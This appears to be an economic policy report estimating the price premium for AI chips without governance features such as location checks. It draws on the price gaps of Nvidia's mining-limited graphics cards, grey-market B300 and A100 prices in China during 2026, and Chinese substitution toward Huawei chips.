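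| Month | RTX 3090 (unlimited) | RTX 3080 Ti (limited) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | $2,962 | $2,187 | $775 |
| July 2021 | $2,599 | $1,905 | $694 |
| August 2021 | $2,607 | $1,815 | $792 |
| September 2021 | $2,863 | $1,880 | $983 |
| October 2021 | $2,818 | $1,851 | $967 |
| November 2021 | $3,107 | $1,916 | $1,191 |
| December 2021 | $2,882 | $1,968 | $914 |
| January 2022 | $2,638 | $1,908 | $730 |
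| April 2022 | $1,770 | $1,291 | $479 |
| May 2022 | $1,438 | $1,134 | $304 |
| June 2022 | $1,098 | $956 | $142 |
| August 2022 | $957 | $836 | $121 |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $897 | $766 | $131 |

The RTX 3090 was also the better card in other ways, and its list price was $300 higher. The last row gives an idea of what those advantages were worth, because it dates from just before Ethereum mining ended, when few people would still have been buying cards to mine. The RTX 3090 then cost $131, or 17%, more. Subtracting either $131 or 17% of the RTX 3080 Ti's price from the November 2021 price gap leaves a mining premium of about $860 to $1,060.

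The gap grew by half between August and November, although TechSpot's monthly reports imply that mining was about equally profitable in both months. Miners' expectations could explain the increase. By the end of November, according to Tom's Hardware, Ethereum had postponed the end of mining to the first half of 2022. The delay gave buyers more time to use the extra hash rate.

Mining revenue fell, which made the RTX 3090's extra speed worth less, and software defeated the limiter, which gave the RTX 3080 Ti much of the same speed. Either change could have closed the gap in 2022, and the price series can't separate their effects. But the gap had already fallen by more than a third between November and January, while the limiter still partly worked, so falling revenue probably explains most of the early decline.

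### Whether gamers got cheaper cards

In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling wrote that Nvidia aimed to get more cards to gamers at better prices. Prices fell after the limited versions arrived, but they also fell for unlimited cards, so only the difference between the two declines could be due to the limiter.

Tom's Hardware recorded some of the year's highest prices in the two weeks to 12 May 2021, shortly before the limited versions shipped. By October, the average eBay price had fallen by 36% for the RTX 3060 Ti, 25% for the RTX 3080 and 19% for the RTX 3070, the three models that switched to limited versions. The RTX 3090, which had no limiter, fell by 13%, and four cards from Nvidia's rival AMD, also without a limiter, fell by between 8% and 19%. On average, prices fell by 27% for the three models that switched and 14% for the five unlimited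 ones.

The limiter could therefore explain a fall of up to about 13 percentage points. Part of this fall was probably due to a larger supply of the RTX 3060 Ti, since eBay sales of that model rose from 261 in those two weeks to 3,782 in October. TechSpot had noticed larger shipments of it in August and thought Nvidia was responding to a new AMD card. Without the RTX 3060 Ti, the difference shrinks to about 9 points.

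Some of the fall in average prices also came from a change in which cards people were selling. The May averages covered unlimited cards, while the October ones included many cheaper limited cards. Gamers benefited from this change because the limited cards were just as good for games, but miners who still wanted the full hash rate did not.

Retail prices followed a similar pattern. The German website 3DCenter found that Nvidia's cards peaked at 304% of list price in 2021 and AMD's at 214%, according to TechPowerUp. Both then fell to about 150%. By October, Nvidia's cards were at 172% of list price and AMD's at 183%, according to Wccftech's *AMD Radeon & NVIDIA GeForce Graphics Card Prices Reach 6-Month High* (2021). The prices of limited cards also seem to have tracked mining profitability less closely. In the second half of 2021, AMD's RX 6700 XT ranged from $730 to $980 on eBay, while the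 mining-limited RTX 3060 stayed between $690 and $750, according to TechSpot (2021).

Other events also affected graphics card prices at the time. China cracked down on mining, and many miners there sold their cards. A change to Ethereum's fees in August reduced miners' income. Distributors made shops buy unwanted parts, such as 50 motherboards for every ten graphics cards, and retailers told TechSpot they recovered the cost by charging more for the cards. Nvidia and AMD also released several new models.

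Whether gamers could find cards more easily is less clear. In August 2021, a survey of TechSpot's YouTube audience found that just under half of those who wanted a new card had bought one, the highest share so far. But people who follow graphics-card videos aren't typical buyers, and the survey couldn't show why some had been able to buy a card. At the end of the year, most of Nvidia's current cards still cost more than twice their list price.

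Gamers gained far more when miners left the market. By the end of June 2022, average eBay prices for current cards had fallen 57% since January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022). In May, 11 of 21 current models were selling at or below list price. Miners were selling used cards by then, so the price drop reflects extra supply as well as lost demand.

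TechPowerUp reported an estimate that miners and scalpers (people who buy scarce goods to resell) made only about 25% of card purchases in early 2021. The collapse in 2022 suggests that a minority of buyers can keep prices far above list when supply is tight and they will pay much more than everyone else.

### Where the miners went

Miners who wanted full speed could buy Nvidia cards made before the limiter, Nvidia models that never had it, or AMD cards, old or new. The RX 5700 XT, a 2019 AMD card, mined at about 55 MH/s. In July 2021, eBay buyers bought 1,467 of them, more than twice as many as AMD's other previous-generation models combined, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. Its average used price rose from $762 in July to $1,007 in November, slightly more than the price of a new RX 6700 XT, which was faster for games.

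The premium on AMD's RX 5700 XT resembles the windfall that owners of legacy AI chips could receive, but Nvidia's limiter caused at most a small part of it. AMD's newer cards had no limiter either, so buyers paid extra for the RX 5700 XT because it was unusually good at mining. As mining became less profitable, the card's price fell by 11% in December and 9% in January.

Few miners seem to have wanted the CMP cards that Nvidia made for them. The fastest was to run at 86 MH/s and use 320 watts, compared with 98 MH/s and 224 watts for an RTX 3080. Smith and Cutress thought it would be worth buying only at about $600. It also had no resale value to gamers because it lacked video outputs, and miners counted on resale when deciding how much to pay. By November 2021, Tom's Hardware was reporting that miners didn't want to pay Nvidia's high prices for the CMP line.

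### Why a company would limit its own cards

*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) explains why a company may deliberately make some of its products worse, even if doing so costs money. One example is an IBM laser printer with an added component that made it print at half the speed of a more expensive model. The slower printer let IBM sell to people who wouldn't pay the full price, without offering the same discount to those who would.

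Suppose 100 gamers would each pay $500 for a card with or without a mining limit, and 100 miners would each pay $1,000 for an unlimited card and $600 for a limited one. Each card costs $300 to make. If the company sells only unlimited cards, its best price is $1,000. Only the miners buy at that price, and the company makes a profit of $70,000. At $500 everyone would buy, but the profit would be $40,000.

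Suppose the company also sells a limited card for $500. The miners would gain $100 each by buying it, so the company has to cut the price of the unlimited card to $900 to keep them from switching. It then makes $60,000 from the miners and $20,000 from the gamers, or $80,000 in total. The miners pay less than before and the gamers get cards, so nobody is worse off. The limit makes this possible because it lowers the card's value to miners but not to gamers.

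Nvidia's case only partly fits the theory. In 2021 it couldn't make enough cards to meet demand, and in the example a company with only 100 cards would earn most by selling them all to miners for $1,000 each. Nvidia also stopped making the unlimited versions of its most popular models, so the premium on those went to resellers and existing owners. The RTX 3090 is closer to the theory's premium version, though Smith reports that Nvidia left it unlimited because its high price already made it less attractive to miners.

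Nvidia's longer-term interests are a better explanation. When an earlier mining boom ended in 2018, miners sold their used cards to gamers, and Nvidia's sales suffered. Smith points out that moving miners to CMP cards would keep those cards off the gaming market later, and that Nvidia could charge more for them. Smith and Cutress add that the shortage risked driving away the gamers Nvidia would need after the boom. Nvidia could pursue these aims without making its cards worse for ordinary gamers, who were its main customers.

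### How the mining limit differs from AI governance features

The graphics cards are in one respect better evidence than AI chips would be. Limited and unlimited versions of the RTX 3060 Ti performed the same at everything except mining, so the price gap between them didn't include a discount for slower performance. An A100 without a governance feature is also an old chip, so an analyst would have to estimate how much its age lowers its price.

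Both versions of the graphics card were legal. A miner who bought the limited one lost revenue but faced no new risk of punishment, so the price gap doesn't measure what evaders would pay to avoid detection. Sellers could also advertise unlimited cards openly. A buyer seeking AI chips to evade detection may have to use intermediaries and accept a higher risk of fraud, which would leave less money to pay for the chip itself.

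The limit was also partial, since a limited card still earned at least half as much from Ethereum as an unlimited one, and sometimes more from another coin. A renewable licence that stopped an AI chip would eliminate all its earnings, while a location check would not reduce its computing power. The $400 gap is therefore a poor estimate of the premium for a chip without either feature.

Miners could calculate their loss from the limiter using a public price. Revenue per MH/s was the same for all of them, so they disagreed mainly about how long mining would last and how well the limiter would resist workarounds. Buyers of AI chips have no comparable figure for the loss from governance features, and they differ both in what they plan to do with the chips and in how much they dislike monitoring.

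Software also soon weakened the limiter. The newly limited cards started shipping in late May 2021, and by mid-August software had cut the loss of hash rate from 50% to 30%. Every miner could download the same program, whereas a car thief has to defeat each immobiliser separately. A workaround for an AI chip's firmware could spread in the same way, reducing the burden for every owner at once, unless each chip needed its own workaround.

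## Prices of restricted and legacy accelerators in China

The price a Chinese company pays for Nvidia's B300 today mainly shows the effect of a sales ban, because the company has no lawful version to buy. Cryptocurrency miners in 2021, by contrast, could lawfully buy graphics cards with or without the mining limit. The Chinese market is still useful evidence of how quickly an old chip can gain value when buyers can't get a new one, because some buyers there have fallen back on legacy chips.

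### From the first controls to late 2025

The United States barred direct sales of the A100 and H100 to China in autumn 2022, though some A100s from earlier orders still arrived. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips. After the US restricted those as well in 2023, Nvidia offered the H20, which had far less computing power. TechPowerUp put the average price of an H800 at about $10,000. None of the three was a governed chip, because their limits were the same for every owner and they sent back no information. They still lowered grey-market prices, because even a weak legal alternative reduces what a buyer will pay a smuggler.

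In 2024 the banned chips cost only a little more in China than elsewhere. Bug's *Nvidijini AI čipovi jeftiniji za najam u Kini nego u SAD-u*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that an H100 cost $23,000 to $30,000 in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, compared with Nvidia's official price of $20,000 to $23,000. The premium is about 23% when measured between the midpoints of these ranges. Online sellers asked $31,000 to $33,000.

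Renting A100s could be cheaper in China than in the US. Small Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, which cost about $10 an hour in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times the small providers' rate.

A chip can be expensive to buy but cheap to rent if many are already installed. Owners gain by renting out idle servers at any price above the running cost, so they undercut each other. Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power smuggled into China tripled in 2025 also suggests that supply was plentiful. At the end of that year, a server with eight B300s, then Nvidia's newest chip, cost about 4 million yuan in China. That was about $590,000 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate Chinese dealers used in 2026. The American price was about $500,000, so the premium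 was only about 18% three years into the ban.

### B300 prices in 2026

The price of a B300 server in China had risen to about 7 million yuan by April 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In June it was above 8 million, according to Financial Times interviews with chip traders cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports prices of more than 15 million for September and more than 17 million for 10 October.

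In late November, dealers in Shenzhen quoted the Washington Post $3 million to $3.4 million for an Nvidia B300 server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Around the same time, three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at about 22 million yuan for some weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). The table compares these prices with the American price each source gives.

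| Date | Price in China (million yuan) | Price in the US (thousand dollars) | Chinese price as a multiple of the US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 | About 500 | 1.2 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | About 7 | About 550 | 1.9 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 | About 400 | Over 2.9 | Thubron |
| September 2026 | Over 15 | About 550 | Over 4.0 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 | About 550 | Over 4.5 | 财经杂志 |
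| Late November 2026 | About 20–23 | 500–600 | 5.0–6.8 | Tom's Hardware |
| Around 1 December 2026 | About 22 | 770–1,200 | 2.7–4.2 | Freedom Bunker |

Reports of Chinese prices are fairly consistent with one another. 雷峰网's *B300半年涨三倍*, published on 3 August, reports that the B300 price had tripled in half a year, which would put it near 12 million yuan, between the June and September figures. However, 凤凰网's *东南亚断货，国内英伟达B300现货价格暴涨三倍* (2026) gives a different starting price of about 7 million yuan at the beginning of 2026, a level that Reuters reported only in April.

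The American prices are much less consistent. The multiple seems to fall between late November and December only because the South China Morning Post used American listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which varied by server manufacturer. Some of the spread probably comes from differences in equipment. A September contract seen by 财经杂志 describes the server as "3T", presumably meaning three terabytes of memory, and memory was becoming expensive. The Chinese price in December was 5.9 times the American price if the American price was still $550,000, and 2.7 times if it was $1.2 million.

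### Rents and purchase prices

At the start of 2026, an eight-chip B300 server rented for 120,000 to 150,000 yuan a month in China, according to 凤凰网. By April the rent on a one-year contract had reached as much as 190,000 yuan, and by mid-November it was 400,000, or 450,000 for urgent orders. A Financial Times survey in June found that Chinese rents for AI chips matched or exceeded American ones, so the discount of 2024 had disappeared.

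A rent of 400,000 yuan a month works out to about $10 an hour for each chip. In the US, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to Liquid Compute's price index. The Chinese rent was about 40% higher, a much smaller gap than the one between purchase prices. The true gap in rents may be wider, because the US figure is an hourly rate and customers who rent by the month usually pay less per hour.

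A server bought for 22 million yuan and rented out for 400,000 yuan a month takes 55 months to earn back its price, before electricity and repairs. At April's prices it would have taken 37 months. In the US, a $550,000 server rented around the clock at $7.19 per chip per hour would take about 13 months, and a $1.2 million server about 29.

The current shortage of computing therefore can't fully explain the Chinese purchase price. A buyer who pays the equivalent of 55 months' rent for a server may expect to resell it at a good price, may have found none to rent, or may want to keep sensitive work on their own machine. The Standard reports, however, that many large Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of American sanctions. Counting on resale is also risky. President Trump has said that the US may allow sales of Blackwell chips to China within two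 to three years, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). Lawful imports would probably lower the price long before the 55 months were up.

### The A100

The price of a server built on the A100 rose in China from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026, when a chip released in 2020 should have been getting cheaper. These are Financial Times figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Over the same months, the price of a B300 server doubled. The RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted workstation card with 96 GB of memory, went from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. The yuan figures are safer to use than the article's dollar figures, because it converts the 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one place and $67,000 in another, and at 6.8 yuan to the dollar it would be $88,000.

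A fairer comparison of the A100 and B300 takes their performance into account. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 performs about 0.31 petaflops (310 trillion calculations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, and a B300 about 2.25 petaflops. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB of memory, and the B300 has 288 GB. The next table assumes eight chips per server and the 80 GB version of the A100.

| Server | Date | Yuan per petaflop (16-bit) | Yuan per GB of chip memory |
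|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Late 2025 | 80,000 | 310 |
| A100 | June 2026 | 240,000 | 940 |
| B300 | Late 2025 | 220,000 | 1,740 |
| B300 | June 2026 | 440,000 | 3,470 |

For the same amount of 16-bit computing, the A100 cost 36% as much as the B300 in late 2025 and 54% as much in June. Matching one B300 server takes just over seven A100 servers, which would have cost 4.3 million yuan in June, compared with 8 million for the B300 server. Electricity explains little of that difference, because the A100 servers would draw only about 33 kilowatts more, which costs about 170,000 yuan a year at 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The discount probably has more to do with age, floor space and the difficulty of dividing one job among seven machines.

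For companies that run finished models, the B300 can be cheaper than the A100. It performs 14 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, a format that many such services can use, while the A100 has no hardware for 4-bit floating-point numbers. At 4 bits, the B300 cost about 71,000 yuan per petaflop in June, less than a third of the A100's price per petaflop at 16 bits. The A100 better suits buyers whose work needs longer formats, or who have only 1 million yuan to spend and can't buy part of a B300 server.

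The B300's price rise is large enough to explain the A100's. About seven A100 servers could replace one B300 server, so when the B300 server's price rises by 4 million yuan, each A100 server becomes worth up to 560,000 yuan more to a buyer with room for all of them. The price of an A100 server rose by up to 400,000 yuan.

The A100's price might have risen even without problems specific to China. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated brief on Nvidia's November earnings call, says that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips at twice the original price. If A100s had also doubled in value everywhere, half of the 400,000-yuan rise would have been unrelated to China. Calculating the Chinese premium would require the price of the same used server in another country.

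A Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that by December B300 servers had long been out of stock, to buy or to rent, and that the best options left were the older H200, H100 and A100. If A100 and B300 prices had kept the same ratio since June, an A100 server would have cost about 1.65 million yuan by December, but this is an extrapolation, not a quoted price.

### Why prices rose

American authorities tightened enforcement at the end of 2025. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened investigations. Four industry sources told Reuters that B300 prices, which had been climbing since early in the year, rose sharply after enforcement put pressure on the grey market. Pollack and Reuter found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices in drug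 markets.

The US approved exports of the H200, but Chinese customs officers blocked it at the border, so buyers who might have switched to this legal supply kept competing for smuggled chips.

Demand was also growing. Chinese AI companies sell their services by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that token use in February and March was six to seven times its December level, according to a Morgan Stanley note that Reuters cited. Those companies would need more chips or more efficient software to keep up.

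Memory also became more expensive worldwide. *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元* (衡宇, 2026) reports that suppliers expect to charge about 17% more for some Nvidia servers from early 2027. That would add about 640,000 yuan to the price of a $550,000 server, which is less than 4% of the roughly 18 million yuan by which the Chinese price of a B300 server rose in a year. Higher memory prices could matter more for the A100, because an old server already contains its memory and the price of the whole machine started at only 200,000 yuan.

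### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy a B300 had been able to rent one in a foreign data centre. The November rule restricts these rentals by requiring licences to supply data centres that sell Chinese companies large amounts of computing. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, three days before it took effect. The data centres it covers have 90 days to comply, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Nvidia was already limiting such rentals. A week before the announcement, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers. After the rule, Nvidia asked its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand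 and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times.

The clearest effect in China was on rents. One reseller said that B300 rents had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, as customers who couldn't buy servers turned to leasing. The effect on purchase prices is less clear. Downing gave a price of $2.8 million, or about 19 million yuan, on 9 November. 凤凰网 gave 23 million on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and resellers cited by the South China Morning Post gave 22 million around 1 December. These quotes came from different sellers, some of whom may have raised their prices in anticipation of the rule. Prices had also risen by 13 million yuan by 10 October, more than a month before the rule took effect, out of a total rise of 18 million for the year.

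The rule left data centres outside China with chips they no longer had customers for. Sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had bought for data centres serving Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, the president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI equipment, told CNBC that the rule had directly caused the surge in chips for sale. Goldman Sachs estimated that work linked to China made up 15% to 25% of data-centre demand in Southeast Asia. Some operators looked for American customers to replace it. The American rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 a month later. Freedom Bunker relays reports that multi-year rents for some advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, but notes that Bloomberg's rental indices showed no such fall.

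Rents rose by about 10% in China and fell by about 7% in the US, so Chinese rents rose by about 18% relative to American ones. A change in worldwide demand or the cost of memory would have moved rents in the same direction in both countries. The rule and Nvidia's halt to shipments are the obvious explanation, although the two periods don't match exactly and the American decline may have begun before the rule.

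The surplus also left thousands of B300s in a region where their owners are struggling to rent them out, while buyers in China offer several times the American price. Location verification is meant to deter owners from selling to those buyers.

### Whether buyers pay the quoted prices

Most of these figures are asking prices, and some of the offers are probably false. 财经杂志 followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to look for B300s. He heard that an owner was staying at a hotel, went there, and found 40 or 50 other brokers waiting. One seller would sell a single server only if the buyer ordered eight more for later delivery. A supposed customer sent him a forged bank statement. After two months he hadn't completed a sale.

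Journalists had similar trouble. Dealers in Huaqiangbei asked a Washington Post reporter for a deposit before showing the chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *美打擊晶片走私導致價格飆漲 輝達設備在中國喊價300萬美元*. The New York Post could not verify the offers it found on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. One of its sources in Shenzhen said anyone who claims on WeChat to have stock is only a middleman. Several middlemen can advertise the same server, so three matching quotes may all come from one owner.

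Servers ordered for later delivery were much cheaper than those in stock. In early August, a B300 server cost about 9.1 million yuan for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks. By 8 September, the price was 10.3 million yuan, including tax, for delivery in 4 to 8 weeks. Servers in stock cost more than 15 million yuan that month.

Doubts about delivery can explain a discount of this size. Suppose a buyer values a server at 15 million yuan and expects to lose the whole payment if it is never delivered. Paying 10.3 million makes sense only if the chance of delivery is at least 69%. The real calculation is more complicated because some buyers would get their money back.

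The penalties were too small to stop sellers from breaking these contracts. The September contract set a penalty of 5% of its value for late delivery and 30% for selling the goods to somebody else. A seller who had promised a server for 7 million yuan and could now sell it for 13 million would pay a 2.1 million penalty and still make 3.9 million more than by honoring the contract. The broker told the magazine that the servers in stock came from broken contracts.

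A bank loan provides evidence about prices that doesn't come from dealers. unwire.hk's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 據報現身上海 出口管制成效再受質疑* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Shanghai Innovation Bank lent 96 million yuan against a rack of 72 chips closely related to the B300. That is 1.3 million yuan per chip, a little under half of the 2.75 million implied by a price of 22 million for eight. Banks usually lend less than the collateral is worth, so the loan is compatible with dealers' quotes. But the rack is a different product, the borrower may have offered other security, and the documents don't show whether the US had licensed the export.

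### What makes up the premium

The server's US price accounts for 3.7 million of the 22 million yuan quoted in December if that price is $550,000, or 8.2 million if it is $1.2 million. If the quote includes China's 13% value-added tax, the tax accounts for another 2.5 million, leaving 11 million to 16 million yuan for the sellers' costs, risks and profits.

Lost shipments are unlikely to explain most of this. In the break-even formula from Becker and colleagues, leaving out punishment and other costs, a smuggler who buys a server for 3.7 million yuan and receives 19.5 million after tax would break even if the authorities seized about 81% of shipments. With the higher American price, the figure is 58%. Both are far above the detection rate of about 25% that Epoch AI assumes. If one server in five were seized, fear of punishment could explain the rest only if smugglers considered the punishment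 for each seized server as bad as losing about 59 million yuan, or nearly $9 million.

A case in Taiwan also suggests that some sellers will do the work for much less. Prosecutors there allege that one group made about $21 million, or about 1.9 million yuan per server, by sending 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to 世界新聞網's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*. The group probably sold before prices peaked, and no court has confirmed the allegation. Even so, the case suggests that most of the December premium came from the scarcity of servers.

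The premium doesn't show how much each cause contributed to that scarcity. Enforcement, the missing H200s and the growth of AI services all affected the market in the same few months. Speculation may also have added to the shortage. One trader told the New York Post that the price could reach $4.5 million within two months, which would give owners who believed it a reason to hold on to their servers. Sales figures for smuggled servers would help separate these causes, but they aren't published.

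These prices do not show that buyers in Shenzhen paid any of the premium to avoid governance features, because they could not choose between a lawful B300 with a location check and an otherwise identical one without it.

The A100's price for a given amount of 16-bit computing rose from 36% to 54% of the B300's in about six months, although neither chip had a compulsory governance feature. If old chips' prices rise as much relative to new ones after location checks become compulsory, an ordinary shortage could again be the reason, and analysts could wrongly attribute the rise to the checks.

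## Substitution toward Chinese and other foreign suppliers

A Chinese company that can't get a B300 can buy a Huawei chip instead. Critics of compulsory location checks fear that buyers in other countries will make the same switch by choice, to keep an American tracking feature out of their data centres. The United States would then lose the sale and the control the feature was meant to provide.

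### The lost-market argument

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critique of the Chip Security Act from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that foreign chipmakers could present themselves as neutral. It predicts that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel will benefit even if their chips are no better. Nvidia also worries that foreign customers who distrust its chips will buy fewer of them. According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, told a House committee in July 2025 that "burdensome" tracking rules could cost too much and still fail.

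For a sale to move abroad, the buyer has to notice the feature, be willing to pay to avoid it, find a foreign chip that can do the work, and be able to get one. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of buyers notice the feature, 30% of those would pay to avoid it, 40% of those could use a foreign chip, and 25% of those can get one. Then 2.4% of buyers would switch. If foreign chips became plentiful enough that everyone who could use one could get one, 9.6% would switch, even if buyers felt the same way about the feature.

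Supporters of the Act reply that buyers have little reason to care about a delay-based check, because it needs no back door or kill switch and doesn't expose the data on the chip. They can also point out that foreign chips are worse and scarcer. According to Transformer, Chinese competitors were far behind in quality and scale in 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, often argues that banning all chip sales to China would push the country to build up its own industry. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports that he made this argument in written remarks to Congress in December 2026. It is easy to confuse with the argument about governance features, but a ban takes the American chip off the market, while a governance feature leaves it on sale with an added burden. Sales that Nvidia lost to a ban are therefore not evidence of what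 a location check would cost it.

### The H20 dispute

The closest thing to a direct test of this substitution began in July 2025, just after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China. Within weeks of that agreement, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20's alleged "backdoor security risks". According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. The Chip Security Act had been introduced in Congress two months earlier.

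Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and the Chinese regulator published no evidence of any. By Nvidia's account, the H20 had no governance features but attracted suspicion because American politicians were discussing them. Proposals alone can evidently make buyers suspicious, so a chipmaker that leaves the features out may gain little trust. Making them compulsory could still do further damage, since Nvidia could no longer make the same denial. When Nvidia demonstrated its optional location software in late 2025, TRT World reported that the regulator had also questioned whether such features could serve as back doors.

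After raising questions, Chinese officials soon began discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, Bloomberg reported in August 2025. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By then, the newspaper said, officials had concluded that Chinese chips matched the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell there. That conclusion gave them a reason to refuse American chips whether or not the chips could be tracked.

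The table shows what Nvidia sold under these conditions. The 2025 figures come from its quarterly results.

| Quarter ending | Product | Sales in China | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | About $4.6 billion | The US began requiring a licence during the quarter |
| July 2025 | H20 | None | The US requirement |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
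| July 2026 | H200 | Under 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | China limited imports |
| October 2026 | Licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion | China limited imports |

American policy explains why sales fell to zero in the summer of 2025. The autumn is more informative, because sales still didn't recover after American licences became available. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had not come through because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. She did not say how much each contributed, and the back-door dispute was only one of the geopolitical issues.

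### The H200 at the border

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that, under the terms that followed in January, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The United States also charged a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country, and it approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

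Chinese customs then received instructions to block the chips. Months after the approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing later let some through, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would have been about a sixth of the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

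Those 600,000 chips are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $10,000 each, they would be worth $6 billion, while licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter were $2.4 billion. Unless the count is too high, Nvidia had probably not recorded most of them as sales. On 17 November, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that she gave no reason, and attributes Beijing's limits to its wish to depend less on American technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused the chips before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

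The Chinese companies themselves seem to have wanted the H200. After a year of official warnings about American chips, they still took thousands when their government allowed it. They were short of computing power at the time, as grey-market prices showed. The suspected tracking probably mattered little to them compared with the value of the chips, at least for ordinary commercial work, though a ministry or a weapons laboratory might have decided differently.

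### Why Chinese orders don't reveal the burden

In the earlier numerical example, a governed chip costs 30, and a half-speed foreign chip is worth 21 after its extra running costs. If the foreign chip costs 15, a buyer prefers it only if the governed chip's burden is more than 14. If the buyer's government pays 10 of that 15, the buyer prefers the foreign chip at any burden above 4. If the government instead blocks the governed chip at the border, even a buyer with no burden will pay 15 for the foreign one, because the only alternative is an empty slot. All three buyers place the same order with the same foreign maker, so an analyst can't infer from the order how much any of them dislikes tracking.

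China has applied this kind of pressure for years. It requires companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that comply with American rules, and promotes domestic chips. CSIS adds that Beijing used earlier export controls to justify heavy investment in chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, and expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as American overreach. If that is right, a location check would give Beijing another argument for a policy it already follows, but could have almost no effect on sales because the policy has already reduced them.

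China's block on H200 imports could instead reflect a dislike of governance features on the part of the state rather than Chinese companies. Chinese security officials have good reasons to fear a chip that reports to an American company, and the government may have blocked imports to act on that fear for every buyer in the country. This explanation fits the H20 dispute better than the H200 block, because officials explicitly raised tracking in the H20 dispute.

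### How much of the market Huawei has

Estimates of Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of the Chinese AI chip market differ widely. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) cites the research firm IDC, which found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. But *Дозапрещались* (2026), drawing partly on figures from a Huawei conference, gives Huawei 50% and Nvidia 8%. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Huang claimed in October 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero.

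IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Those choices might explain how Nvidia could ship 678,000 chips while reporting almost no Chinese data-centre revenue. Smuggling can't explain the whole gap between the estimates, because removing every Nvidia chip from IDC's total raises Huawei's share only to 43%. The 50% figure must rest on a different period or measure, such as sales value instead of number of chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has also claimed that Huawei outsells Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has independently verified this.

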